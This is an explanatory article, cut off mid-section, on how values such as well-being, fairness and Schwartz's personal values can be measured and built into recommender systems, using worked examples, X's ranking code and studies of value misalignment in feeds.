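# Building Human Values into Collaborative, Content-Based and Learning-to-Rank Recommenders

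## How recommenders work and where a value can enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person. Social networks use recommenders to fill feeds, shops use them to suggest products, and streaming services use them to choose the next film or song. The main difference from a search engine is that a recommender usually works without a query, so it has to infer what the person wants from data the service already has. Most large services train their recommenders to predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.

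*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) draws on the experience of academics, civil-society researchers and people from companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. It defines engagement as ordinary behaviour on a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else, though sometimes the correlation doesn't hold. It borrows its definition of a value from design research: "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This includes personal values such as tradition or independence, ethical criteria such as fairness, and well-being. Click logs don't record any of these directly, so building one into a recommender requires a number that represents it (a value signal) and a place in the software to use that number.

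### Five articles and three places

Suppose a reading app has five articles and room to show three. A model has predicted how likely one reader is to click on each. The app also surveys people after they finish an article, and the value signal is the share who said it was worth their time.

| Article | Predicted click probability | Value signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 |
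| D | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Ranking by clicks alone shows A, B and C, in that order. A comes first although only one in ten readers was glad of it afterwards, and E, which eight in ten thought was worth their time, does not appear. The numbers are invented, and were chosen so that the two columns would give different rankings.

### From the log to the screen and back

Most large services produce something like the click column in the same way, starting from a log of user behaviour and a pool of items. X (formerly Twitter) separates explicit signals in its log, such as likes and replies, from implicit ones, such as profile visits. Moderators and their software have already removed items that break the service's rules from the pool.

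The pool may still hold billions of items, too many to score one by one while someone waits. Candidate generation uses a fast test to cut it to a few hundred or a few thousand. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that keeps an item if the vector (list of numbers) that describes it is close enough to the vector that describes the user. This similarity threshold is deliberately loose because later stages can move a bad candidate down the list but can't add back a good item that was dropped.

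A slower, more accurate model then scores each candidate. In the next step, re-ranking, the software compares the high scorers with one another so that five reports of the same football match don't fill the page.

X has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow a post through these stages. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) does this with the 2025 release, using a reply written by a paying ("Blue-verified") user and scored for a viewer who doesn't follow the author. The reply is one of about 1,700 candidates and arrives through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. A filter drops it if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it. Other services attach the author's verification status, a similarity score between viewer and post and, if X has switched that layer on, labels from its language model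 Grok. A ranking model predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, and their weighted sum is the base score. With the default settings, the code multiplies that score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56.25% of it. Optional filters remove gore, adult content, spam and violence. The last step mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

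Several of those steps are judgments about what matters, whether or not anyone at X thought of them that way. Somebody decided that posts more than two days old should be left out of the ranking, and that a reply should keep only three quarters of its score.

The system logs what people do with the list and uses that log in the next round of training. This feedback makes the log lopsided. If the reading app keeps showing A, B and C, it collects no clicks or survey answers for D and E. Simulations have repeatedly produced a loop in which a system narrows what it offers and people's tastes narrow in response, though Stray and colleagues call the evidence from real services mixed.

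### Three ways to produce a score

Collaborative filtering recommends from patterns in many people's behaviour and needs no knowledge of what the items contain. Picture a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Almost all of it is blank: in the book-review data that Doting (2026), in *On the Same Page?*, a Delft master's thesis on values in book recommenders, took from the site Goodreads, 99.7% of the cells were empty. Matrix factorisation fills in the blanks. It gives each person a short vector p and each item a short vector q, and predicts

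score = p · q

which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. If the reader's vector is (1, 0.5) and article A's is (0.7, 0.4), the score is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. If C's is (0.2, 0.8), it gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Training typically starts from random vectors and nudges them until the products match the behaviour on record.

The entries of these vectors are called latent factors, and their meanings are not fixed in advance. One might track celebrity gossip, or nothing that anyone could name. This makes it hard to build in a value, because there is no "worth your time" entry for a designer to increase. The method also cannot handle a new article that nobody has clicked yet, which is known as the cold-start problem.

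Content-based filtering copes better with new items, since it recommends those whose described attributes match a profile of the person. A common measure of the match is cosine similarity:

similarity = (profile · item) / (length of profile × length of item)

Suppose the app describes articles by two topics, politics and science, and the reader's history gives a profile of (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. If article B is wholly about politics, (1, 0), and article C is wholly about science, (0, 1), their similarities to the profile are 0.8 and 0.6. The reasons for a recommendation are also easy to see. But the quality of the recommendations is limited by the quality of the article descriptions, and the method tends to recommend articles similar to those the reader has already read.

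Learning to rank trains a model on examples of better and worse orderings. The model can take any inputs at all; what defines the family is the training. In the pairwise version each example is a pair of items of which one, the winner, belongs above the other, and the loss (the quantity that training tries to shrink) is

loss = −ln σ(score of winner − score of loser), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Say the model scores A at 0.9 and C at 0.6. If A is the winner in the example, the loss is 0.55. If C is the winner, the loss is 0.85, and training will raise C's score relative to A's. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders end to end, lists RankNet and LambdaMART as pairwise methods, and ListNet and SoftRank as listwise methods, which train on a whole ordering at a time.

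The families overlap a good deal. One of the systems that Doting tested keeps the user and item vectors of matrix factorisation but trains them with a pairwise loss, so that a book the person has chosen scores above one they haven't. This makes it both a collaborative filter and a learning-to-rank system. Large services usually feed both collaborative and content features into a learned ranker. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the ranker that X released in 2023, which takes several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and their past engagement. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential ranker, which treats a member's past actions as an ordered series.

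### Measuring an ordering

Accuracy is usually measured with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which reflects how near the top of a list the items known to be relevant appear. In its simplest form, a relevant item in position k scores 1/log₂(k + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. NDCG is the list's total score divided by the highest total that any ordering could have scored, so it lies between 0 and 1.

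If the reader clicked A and B, and clicked articles count as relevant, the list A, B, C scores 1.63 out of a possible 1.63, so its NDCG is 1. If the relevant articles are instead C and E, the two that most people found worth their time, the same list scores only 0.5, for C in third place, and its NDCG is 0.5/1.63 = 0.31. A reported NDCG is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted as relevant. Doting counted books that the reader had given four or five stars, which is closer to approval than a click is.

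Kendall's tau measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for exact reversals. The five articles rank A, B, C, D, E by clicks and C, E, D, B, A by value signal. The two orderings agree on only two of the ten pairs (C above D and C above E), so tau is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6.

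A variant, tau-b, corrects for ties. Doting used it to compare each reader's ranking of ten personal values with the ranking expressed in the descriptions of the books a system recommended. Ties were common because all the values a text never mentions get the same score.

### Six places for a value

The earliest place a value can enter is the data. Stray and colleagues name behaviour, surveys and human annotation as three sources. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and the Swedish public broadcaster has its editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. Behavioural data outnumber survey answers by many orders of magnitude, so companies often train a model to predict how a person would answer the survey and use the predictions for everyone. The reading app could use such a model to estimate what a particular reader would think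 of article E without asking them.

A value can also be added as a feature, which is one more input to the scoring model. Doting did this with a profile of each reader's personal values, estimated from the words in their reviews. But if the model still trains on clicks, it will use a "worth your time" score only to predict clicks better, and it may well learn that worthwhile articles get fewer of them. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a feature helps or hurts an item's ranking. For example, verification status is an input to X's ranking model, but Bekavac and Mayer could not establish from the code whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

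Changing the training objective is more direct. Engineers can train on pairs of articles in which the worthwhile one is labelled the winner, or add a regulariser, a term that penalises an unwanted property of the model. Stray and colleagues describe a regulariser that penalises the share of "unhealthy" content among the users who get the most of it, so that the system can't achieve a good average while showing a few people a lot of that content.

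Then there is the combination of scores. The formula that Li and Gao take from X's code is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement and each w is its weight. They point out that the two halves are different sorts of thing. The probabilities are forecasts, and can be right or wrong. The weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 system a reply weighed 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. A value signal can join the sum with a value weight of its own, and no one has to retrain the click model to add it. The weakness is that everything in a sum can be traded for everything else: enough predicted clicks will outweigh a dismal value signal. Li and Gao call this fungibility, and they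 blame it for some of the reach of low-credibility posts.

Some values apply to the whole list rather than to any single article, such as whether three articles cover a range of opinion or all come from one publisher. Re-ranking is the usual stage for handling these values. It can move E onto the screen, but only if E made it through candidate generation.

The sixth place a value can enter is through controls the reader sets. The app could offer a slider that sets the value weight, or a button for "less like this". Stray and colleagues report that most people never use such controls, often because they don't know about them. Most readers will therefore get the default setting.

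Newer systems may not have all six. *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, describes the cascade of retrieval, ranking and re-ranking as the industry's common blueprint for a decade, and lists systems that now replace parts of it. The OneRec models combine retrieval and ranking, and GPR covers the full pipeline for advertisements. When a single model generates the list, there may be no separate sum in which to include a value weight. The value then has to be added during training or applied after the list is finished.

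## Choosing the value and measuring it

The reading app's value signal is based on a "worth your time" question, and a different question might have promoted different articles. Choosing the question means deciding which value the app should serve and what number will represent it.

### Personal values, criteria and outcomes

Much of the research on values in recommenders starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of personal values. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". Someone who values security in this sense values it at work, at home and when voting. Schwartz derived ten such values from a 56-item questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers filled in across 20 countries. A later version of the theory, based on 6,059 people in ten countries,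 has 19 values.

The values form a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motives and no sharp borders between them, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change, which includes stimulation and thinking for oneself, lies opposite conservation, which includes tradition, security and conformity. Self-enhancement (achievement, dominance) lies opposite self-transcendence (caring, tolerance, protection of nature). A value profile is therefore most informative as an order of priorities. Most people will agree that security and kindness both matter, but they differ over which should give way.

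Fairness, diversity and accuracy of information are criteria for what a system shows and to whom, and a list of recommendations can meet them whether or not the reader cares about them. The broadest list of values for recommenders, by Stray and colleagues, mixes these criteria with personal values and well-being. They merged a survey of AI ethics policies, a BBC user-research project and two compilations from the engineering body IEEE, then added items from virtue ethics, the feminist ethic of care and African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds between people. About 40 people from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, rated how much each value mattered for one type of recommender, then debated the list in small groups.

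Some values on the list conflict, such as free expression with safety and privacy with usefulness. A platform that respects privacy won't try to infer that a user has a disease, even if an early warning would help them. Stray and colleagues also point out that some values are mostly means to others. Privacy, transparency and control matter largely because they serve autonomy, justice or people's good, so a team that adds explanations to its recommendations still has to check whether they made users more autonomous.

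A fairness criterion must also specify whom it is meant to be fair to. Fairness to creators concerns exposure, the share of attention their items receive, while fairness to users concerns the quality of service each group gets. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, report that Spotify's working definition counts a playlist as fair if it contains artists at different levels of popularity. An engineer can compute that, but it is much narrower than what most people mean by fairness.

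Well-being is an outcome in a person's life rather than a property of an article or list. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". The evidence that Stray and colleagues collected on social media and well-being is mixed. In one experiment, people who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks reported better well-being. In a study of over 2,000 college students, those who used social media more also reported more life satisfaction and social trust. Few studies separate the effect of ranking from everything else about social media, so an engineer can't tell from either result what to change in a recommender.

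Suppose article E is a small local publisher's report on a food bank. It expresses caring, which matters if the reader holds that value. Showing it also gives the publisher some exposure, which matters for fairness. Neither fact is much evidence about whether the reader will be better off next month.

### What would count as well-being

A team that has chosen well-being as its value still has to define it. In *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute asks designers whether well-being consists in feeling happy or in having certain good things, such as friends and health care. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of well-being, and the reading app would measure a different signal under each.

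Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. The natural way to measure this is to ask people to rate their mood or enjoyment while they read or soon after. Desire-satisfaction theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The "worth your time" survey comes close to measuring that, and clicks would too if every click expressed a real desire. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. They would measure whether readers had learned anything or seen more of their friends, and they would need someone to decide what belongs on the list.

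These signals can disagree in practice. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" picks and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was better spent on the "ideal" picks and were more willing to pay for the service that supplied them and to use it again. The choice of which algorithm to launch would therefore have depended on whether the designer was a hedonist who measured enjoyment on the spot or a desire theorist who surveyed people afterwards.

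### Who decides

By default, the operator chooses which values the recommender should serve. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues object that companies then fix only the problems their designers notice, which favours issues that affect the designers' own social circles and builds in the designers' moral views.

An alternative is to let each user decide. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave people controls for weighting values in their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. But users can make choices that harm themselves or others. Stray and colleagues give the case of someone whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder and who asks for dieting videos. If research shows that such videos make the disorder worse, is the platform allowed, or even obliged, to refuse to recommend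 them?

A service can also affect people who never use it, such as residents of a quiet street onto which a navigation app sends traffic. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) included such people in a project on digital archives. Its 25 participants came from five groups, two of which almost never use the platform but may be affected by it. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also had views about what other people should see, which no personal setting can express.

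Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe an example of shared control at a volunteer food-delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. Each model ranked the options for assigning deliveries, and a Borda count combined the rankings by giving each option points for its place in each one. Distribution improved, and the participants thought the process fair. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that such co-design should extend to the objective function and the evaluation measures. Outsiders have very little influence if they can comment on the interface but engineers choose what to optimise.

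Stakeholder participation also has limits. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, warns against taking stakeholders' stated values at face value. Some people think it is important to treat those of another race differently, but that doesn't make discrimination valuable. He proposes joint deliberation about which values people have reason to hold, rather than leaving designers to overrule stakeholders on their own. He also warns that a negotiated compromise may mostly reflect the wishes of the most powerful participants.

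An operator who replaces article A with article E can be accused of paternalism, because the reader clicks on A and someone at the company has decided that E would be better for them. The usual reply is that ranking by engagement is also a choice, since someone at X had to pick the weights for replies and likes.

The reply is right that there is no neutral default, but that doesn't justify every departure from clicks. If the app promotes E because readers said afterwards that it was worth their time, it is weighing their clicks against their own later judgment. The charge of paternalism has much more force if the app promotes E because an editor admires it, since the judgment is then someone else's. Sometimes it may be right to accept the charge, and the eating-disorder case is a good candidate.

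### When behaviour misreports preferences

Clicks and survey answers differ sharply for article A. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a company can misjudge what its users want by trusting what they do over what they say, even if it cares only about their happiness. They imagine a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

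Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 gets an average value v̄ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the user opens the app at all,

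expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that system 2 wants. The second covers the items the user consumes after having had enough, each of which adds no value and subtracts W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose that v̄ = 2 and W = 1 on the reading app.

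| Articles on offer | Session length | Benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Articles that stay interesting for longer (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish articles (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish articles (q = 0.8, p = 0.833) | 10 | 0 |

The app can observe the middle column but not the last one. Two of these changes double the session from five articles to ten. One doubles the reader's benefit and the other reduces it to zero, so the engineers can't tell from session length alone which change they have made. If p rises any further, the benefit turns negative, system 2 stops opening the app and engagement drops from ten articles to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users.

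Moreishness can help the reader up to a point. Suppose that more moreish articles are also better, so that v̄ = 2 + p. As p goes from 0 to 0.55, the reader's benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5, and engagement rises too. Beyond that, engagement keeps growing but the benefit falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.9. An app that optimises for engagement would help its readers at first and later harm them, while its engagement figures kept rising.

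This is a theoretical model, so it shows what could happen but not how often. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, and a hedonist might object that the pleasure of the fortieth video counts too. But some behaviour is still useful evidence. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so engineers can learn something from return visits that they can't learn from session length.

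### The case for trusting behaviour

Stated ideals also have problems. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with what they clicked. The category a reader clicked most was among their declared interests in 77% of cases. The full sets of categories overlapped much less, with an average Jaccard index (the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.23. Shuffling the declared interests among readers still gave 62% and 0.16. Readers' own declarations matched their clicks better than the shuffled ones did, but a feed built from them alone would have missed much of what these people read.

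*Compass* (2026) notes that people also struggle to put their preferences into words. It reports that feeds ranked by behaviour keep users longer than chronological ones. This gives less support for relying on behaviour than it seems to, because staying longer is itself behaviour and, like eating the chips, may not reflect what people value.

Asking people about the items that an engagement ranking picks is more informative. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter users, who slightly preferred the tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline to those in a chronological one. The result reversed for political tweets. Users were less likely to prefer the ones the ranking selected, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. So behaviour seems a fair guide to what people want from much of a feed, but a poor one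 for the part that makes them angry. If that holds elsewhere, a team would do better to check its engagement data by type of content than to accept or reject it as a whole.

### From a value to a requirement

A team that has chosen a value such as privacy or well-being must decide what it means and what it requires in a particular product before it can build anything. Van de Poel calls the first step conceptualising the value and the second specifying it. In a health app, for example, if privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a record of what each user has agreed to share and a screen for changing it. If it means that information should flow only where people consider it appropriate, the designers must first find out what the norms are. Most people, for instance, will share a diagnosis with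 their doctor but not with their employer.

For the second job, Van de Poel uses a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. In his best-known example, housing for hens, the value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. A designer can also work up the hierarchy by asking what a requirement is for, which often reveals a value that nobody had stated. At the Delft lecture, an audience member objected that someone who cares about hens might refuse to design a cage at all. Van de Poel conceded that his method starts only after someone has decided to design one.

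The Slovak research institute KInIT applied the hierarchy to recommenders in the HERMES project with an e-commerce company (Kompan, 2026, *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*). The researchers first sorted everyone the recommender might affect by how strongly it affected their values and how much say they had in its design. They gave priority in recruitment to people who were strongly affected but seldom heard. Participants rated 31 values, based on a list by Stray and colleagues, on a five-point scale, and each group's ten highest-rated values shaped its workshop scenarios. The company's staff, outside stakeholders and technical collaborators each had their own three-hour group workshop. The researchers then reviewed the recordings and noted the values, norms, requirements and solutions that came up, and where people's expectations conflicted.

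According to KInIT's *Project HERMES*, business staff emphasised organisational goals and efficiency, outsiders emphasised well-being and effects on society, and developers were drawn to values they could turn into software, such as transparency and accuracy. Developers usually write the requirements, so a value with no obvious metric can be left out without anyone having argued against it.

The workshops produced a checklist of 23 items, one of which is that users can edit the information about themselves that the recommender uses. This item plausibly derives from the norm that shoppers should decide what information about them a shop may use, which in turn derives from the value of control. The technical solution might be a settings page that lists the user's inferred interests, each with a delete button.

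Kompan then tried the checklist on Booking.com and the bookseller Martinus.sk. Neither lets users edit their profile, and only Booking.com lets them turn personalisation off permanently. For Booking.com, nine of the 23 answers are "N/A", including whether it profiles people by sensitive information and whether it checks if its recommendations disadvantage any groups. Kompan notes that some items require inside knowledge of the platform. Other items are too vague for a site to fail. For example, both sites pass the item on providing "desired values of novelty and serendipity", which doesn't specify a number.

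Requirements for different values sometimes conflict, and Van de Poel lists several ways to resolve this. A designer can put the values on one scale and maximise the total, as a weighted sum of scores does. A designer can also set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. On the reading app, a minimum value signal of 0.3 removes article A no matter how many people click on it. Other options are to specify one of the values differently or to look for a new design that avoids the conflict.

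### Ways to get a number

How to measure a value depends partly on what kind of value it is. The standard tool for personal values is a questionnaire, but the one that measures Schwartz's 19 values has 57 items, which is long for someone who opened an app to read the news. The answers also describe only the reader, so the app still needs a separate measure of the values each article expresses.

A satisfaction survey is shorter, and it measures how satisfied a particular reader was with a particular article. A model trained on the answers can predict those of the many people who didn't respond. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues found that many companies follow much the same routine. Staff identify a concept, collect human labels or survey answers for it, train a classifier and use its output to adjust the ranking. In an early case, clickbait, companies first tried simple measures such as how long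 people spent on a page before coming back, and later found that classifiers trained on human-labelled examples worked better.

Any bias or error in the survey answers carries over into the predictions. The reading app surveys only people who finish an article, so if half of A's readers gave up in disgust, even its score of 0.1 is too high. The survey may also measure the value poorly. Facebook changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", an explicit proxy for well-being, but by 2021 it had published nothing on whether users' well-being had changed.

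Word dictionaries can be used to measure values in text. The Personal Values Dictionary, which Ponizovskiy and colleagues developed in 2020 from Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters, lists words associated with each of Schwartz's values. Software counts how often a text uses the words on each list. This takes little computation, and anyone can see why a text got its score. But word counts produce many ties, which Doting had to correct for.

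A simple count also gives an attack on tradition the same score as a defence of it. Borenstein and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by training classifiers to detect whether a text is for or against a value. They found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in a Reddit forum for abolishing the monarchy. Researchers can validate any such tool by comparing its scores for people's writing with the same people's questionnaire answers. Agreement between the two would show that the tool can recover an author's values, but it would be weaker evidence that the tool works on publishers' descriptions of books, because publishers write those to sell the books.

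Large language models can label a text without a word list and can account for context and irony. They have made it practical to score every post in a feed for 19 values at once. It is less clear what a correct label would be.

### One post, many readings

*Whose Values?* is the most thorough study of that problem. Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 other people rate 30 posts each. The raters, who had all completed a short training and passed a test of whether they understood the values, scored how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts.

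The raters still disagreed a great deal. For each post, the researchers compared two raters' orderings of the 19 values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.201. In one example, a post pointing out that not every disability is visible, all the raters saw concern for others and none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility, since only some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what we assume of other people.

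The correlation overstates the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and a small change in one rating can move a value past many others in the ranking. If two people each see only one value in a post, but a different one, their correlation is slightly below zero even though they agree on the other 17. Epstein and colleagues therefore treat the correlation as a lower bound on agreement and use it mainly to compare methods.

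| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of all the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The adjustment in the last row uses each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. To choose them, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on every value, then picked the post-value pairs that best captured how the raters differed. None of the 25 questions is about humility, even though individual raters differed from the average on it about as much as on any value, so the set could probably be improved.

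Some of the disagreement is related to people's own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, people who held the value tended to see it in posts either more often or less often than others did, which suggests that they project their own values onto what they read. A team that hires a few people to label its training data will build those people's projections into the value signal.

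Whether to adjust labels to the individual depends on the kind of value. If the app is meant to show a reader articles that express what she cares about, the labels should reflect her own reading of them. If it is meant to show her accurate information, the labels should follow the same standard for every reader, because a false report is still false when a reader finds it convincing.

### What people value and what X amplifies

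Researchers can compare a feed with its reader's values by using a questionnaire for the reader and a labeller for the posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* with 715 American X users, whom they recruited in September and October 2024 to match the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which is X's ranked selection. The team labelled the posts with the method from *Whose Values?* and estimated how the values in a followed account's post affected the post's chance of being amplified in the ranked feed.

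X amplified posts that expressed conservation values (a coefficient of 0.133) and, more weakly, openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts that expressed self-transcendence (−0.054) and self-enhancement (−0.036). Conservation and openness to change are opposites on Schwartz's circle, as are self-transcendence and self-enhancement, so the ranking didn't simply favour one side of the circle. Among the individual values, X amplified rule conformity, societal security and tradition most, and demoted caring and dependability most.

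The main result is that people followed accounts that broadly reflected their values, but X tended to pick the posts from those accounts that reflected them least. The values in followed accounts' posts matched each person's stated order of values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. For the values that X's ranking amplified, the correlation was −0.150.

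To find out why, the researchers looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected.

| Rank correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Because X gives replies far more weight than likes, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may form. If a Democrat replies to a post she objects to, X's ranker learns that she replies to such posts and shows her more of them. The loop would affect Republicans less because their replies are less often arguments with posts that conflict with their values. Engagement across the platform also fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

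The evidence is much stronger for the mismatch than for this explanation of it. A preregistered replication again found a clearly negative correlation between amplification and values for Democrats (−0.199), though for Republicans it was slightly positive (0.037). The engagement data, by contrast, come from 961 labelled events by 149 people. Only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the confrontation mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. X has since cut the weight of replies, so the ranking they measured in 2024 is not the current one.

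Random labelling errors are less worrying than systematic ones because they would pull the correlations towards zero and couldn't by themselves produce a negative one. A systematic error could, for instance if the labeller tended to mark any angry political post as expressing tradition.

People's stated values predicted whom they followed and what they liked, and predicted what they reposted best. Since these are all behaviour, it is hard to believe that stated values are only flattering self-descriptions and that the ranked feed shows what people are really like. If the result holds up, a team that has only behavioural data could still get closer to its users' values by learning more from follows and reposts and less from replies.

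## Adding values to collaborative filtering

A collaborative filter learns only from behaviour, so a good questionnaire and a good labeller are not enough to add values to it. If article E expresses caring and a reader holds that value, a table of clicks contains neither fact, though her clicks may hint at her values.

Engineers can build a human value into collaborative filtering in four ways. They can give the model extra information about each user, change the behaviour data it trains on, or add a term to the training objective. They can also design the model so that one number in it measures that value, as X's Community Notes does.

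### Value profiles as side information

Side information means data about users or items other than their recorded behaviour. In the version that Doting tested, the formula for a score changes from p · q to

score = q_i · (p_u + W v_u)

The latent vectors p_u and q_i belong to reader u and article i, as before. The new term, v_u, is the reader's value profile, with one number for each of Schwartz's ten values. W is a grid of numbers that converts those ten into latent factors, so with two factors it has two rows and ten columns. Training determines W and the latent vectors together, and all readers share the same W.

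Suppose the reading app retrains its model this way. One reader's p is then (1.0, 0.2), and multiplying W by her profile gives (−0.2, 0.6). The two vectors add up to (0.8, 0.8).

| Article | Latent vector | Score from p alone | Score with the value profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| C | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.66 | 1.04 |

The profile moves C above A, although nothing about either article has changed.

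To build a profile, Doting joined all of a reader's book reviews into one text and used the 1,080 words of the Personal Values Dictionary to find the share of words that belong to each value. The score for a value is its share minus the average share across all ten values. If 1.2% of a reader's words are about caring, 0.1% are about power and the average is 0.4%, the reader scores +0.8 for caring and −0.3 for power. Subtracting the average matters because some people use far more value-laden words than others, whatever their priorities.

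This takes a fair amount of writing, and newcomers have written nothing. Profiles varied more from year to year among readers with few reviews, so Doting kept only readers with at least four reviews a year. Recommenders that use personality traits, such as extraversion, solve this more simply by asking users. According to *A Survey on Personality-Aware Recommendation Systems* (Dhelim, Aung and colleagues, 2021), designers of these systems prefer questionnaires of five to ten items, which people can fill in when they register. The usual formula is close to Doting's and adds to p_u one learned vector for each attribute, such as a trait or an age group.

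Side information from a questionnaire helps new readers most. If a reader has no clicks yet, p is (0, 0) and only the profile personalizes her scores. The reader in the example would get −0.12 for A and 0.38 for C, so the app could rank the two on her first visit. As her clicks accumulate, training can give her whatever p fits them best, even one that cancels out W v, so the profile tends to matter less the longer she stays. The profile doesn't help with new articles, because an article that nobody has clicked has no useful q.

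A more serious limitation, as with any feature in a model trained on clicks, is that W captures what people with a given profile tend to click, which may not reflect their values. If readers who care about tradition click on angry stories about its decline, W will lead the model to recommend more of those stories to them. On X, Democrats' replies ran slightly against their own values, so a model trained on replies could use the profile to find posts they are more likely to argue with. Book ratings are probably a safer source, and Doting found that adding the profiles brought recommendations closer to readers' values.

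The latent factors still have no names, but the model can be inspected. Multiplying an article's vector by W gives ten numbers, one for each value, showing how much one point of that value adds to the article's score. An auditor could list the articles whose scores the value "tradition" raises most and read them.

### Neighbours with similar values

An older kind of collaborative filter doesn't use latent factors. It finds the readers most similar to the user, called neighbours, and recommends what they liked. Here a value profile can change who counts as similar:

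similarity = α × (similarity of ratings) + (1 − α) × (similarity of value profiles)

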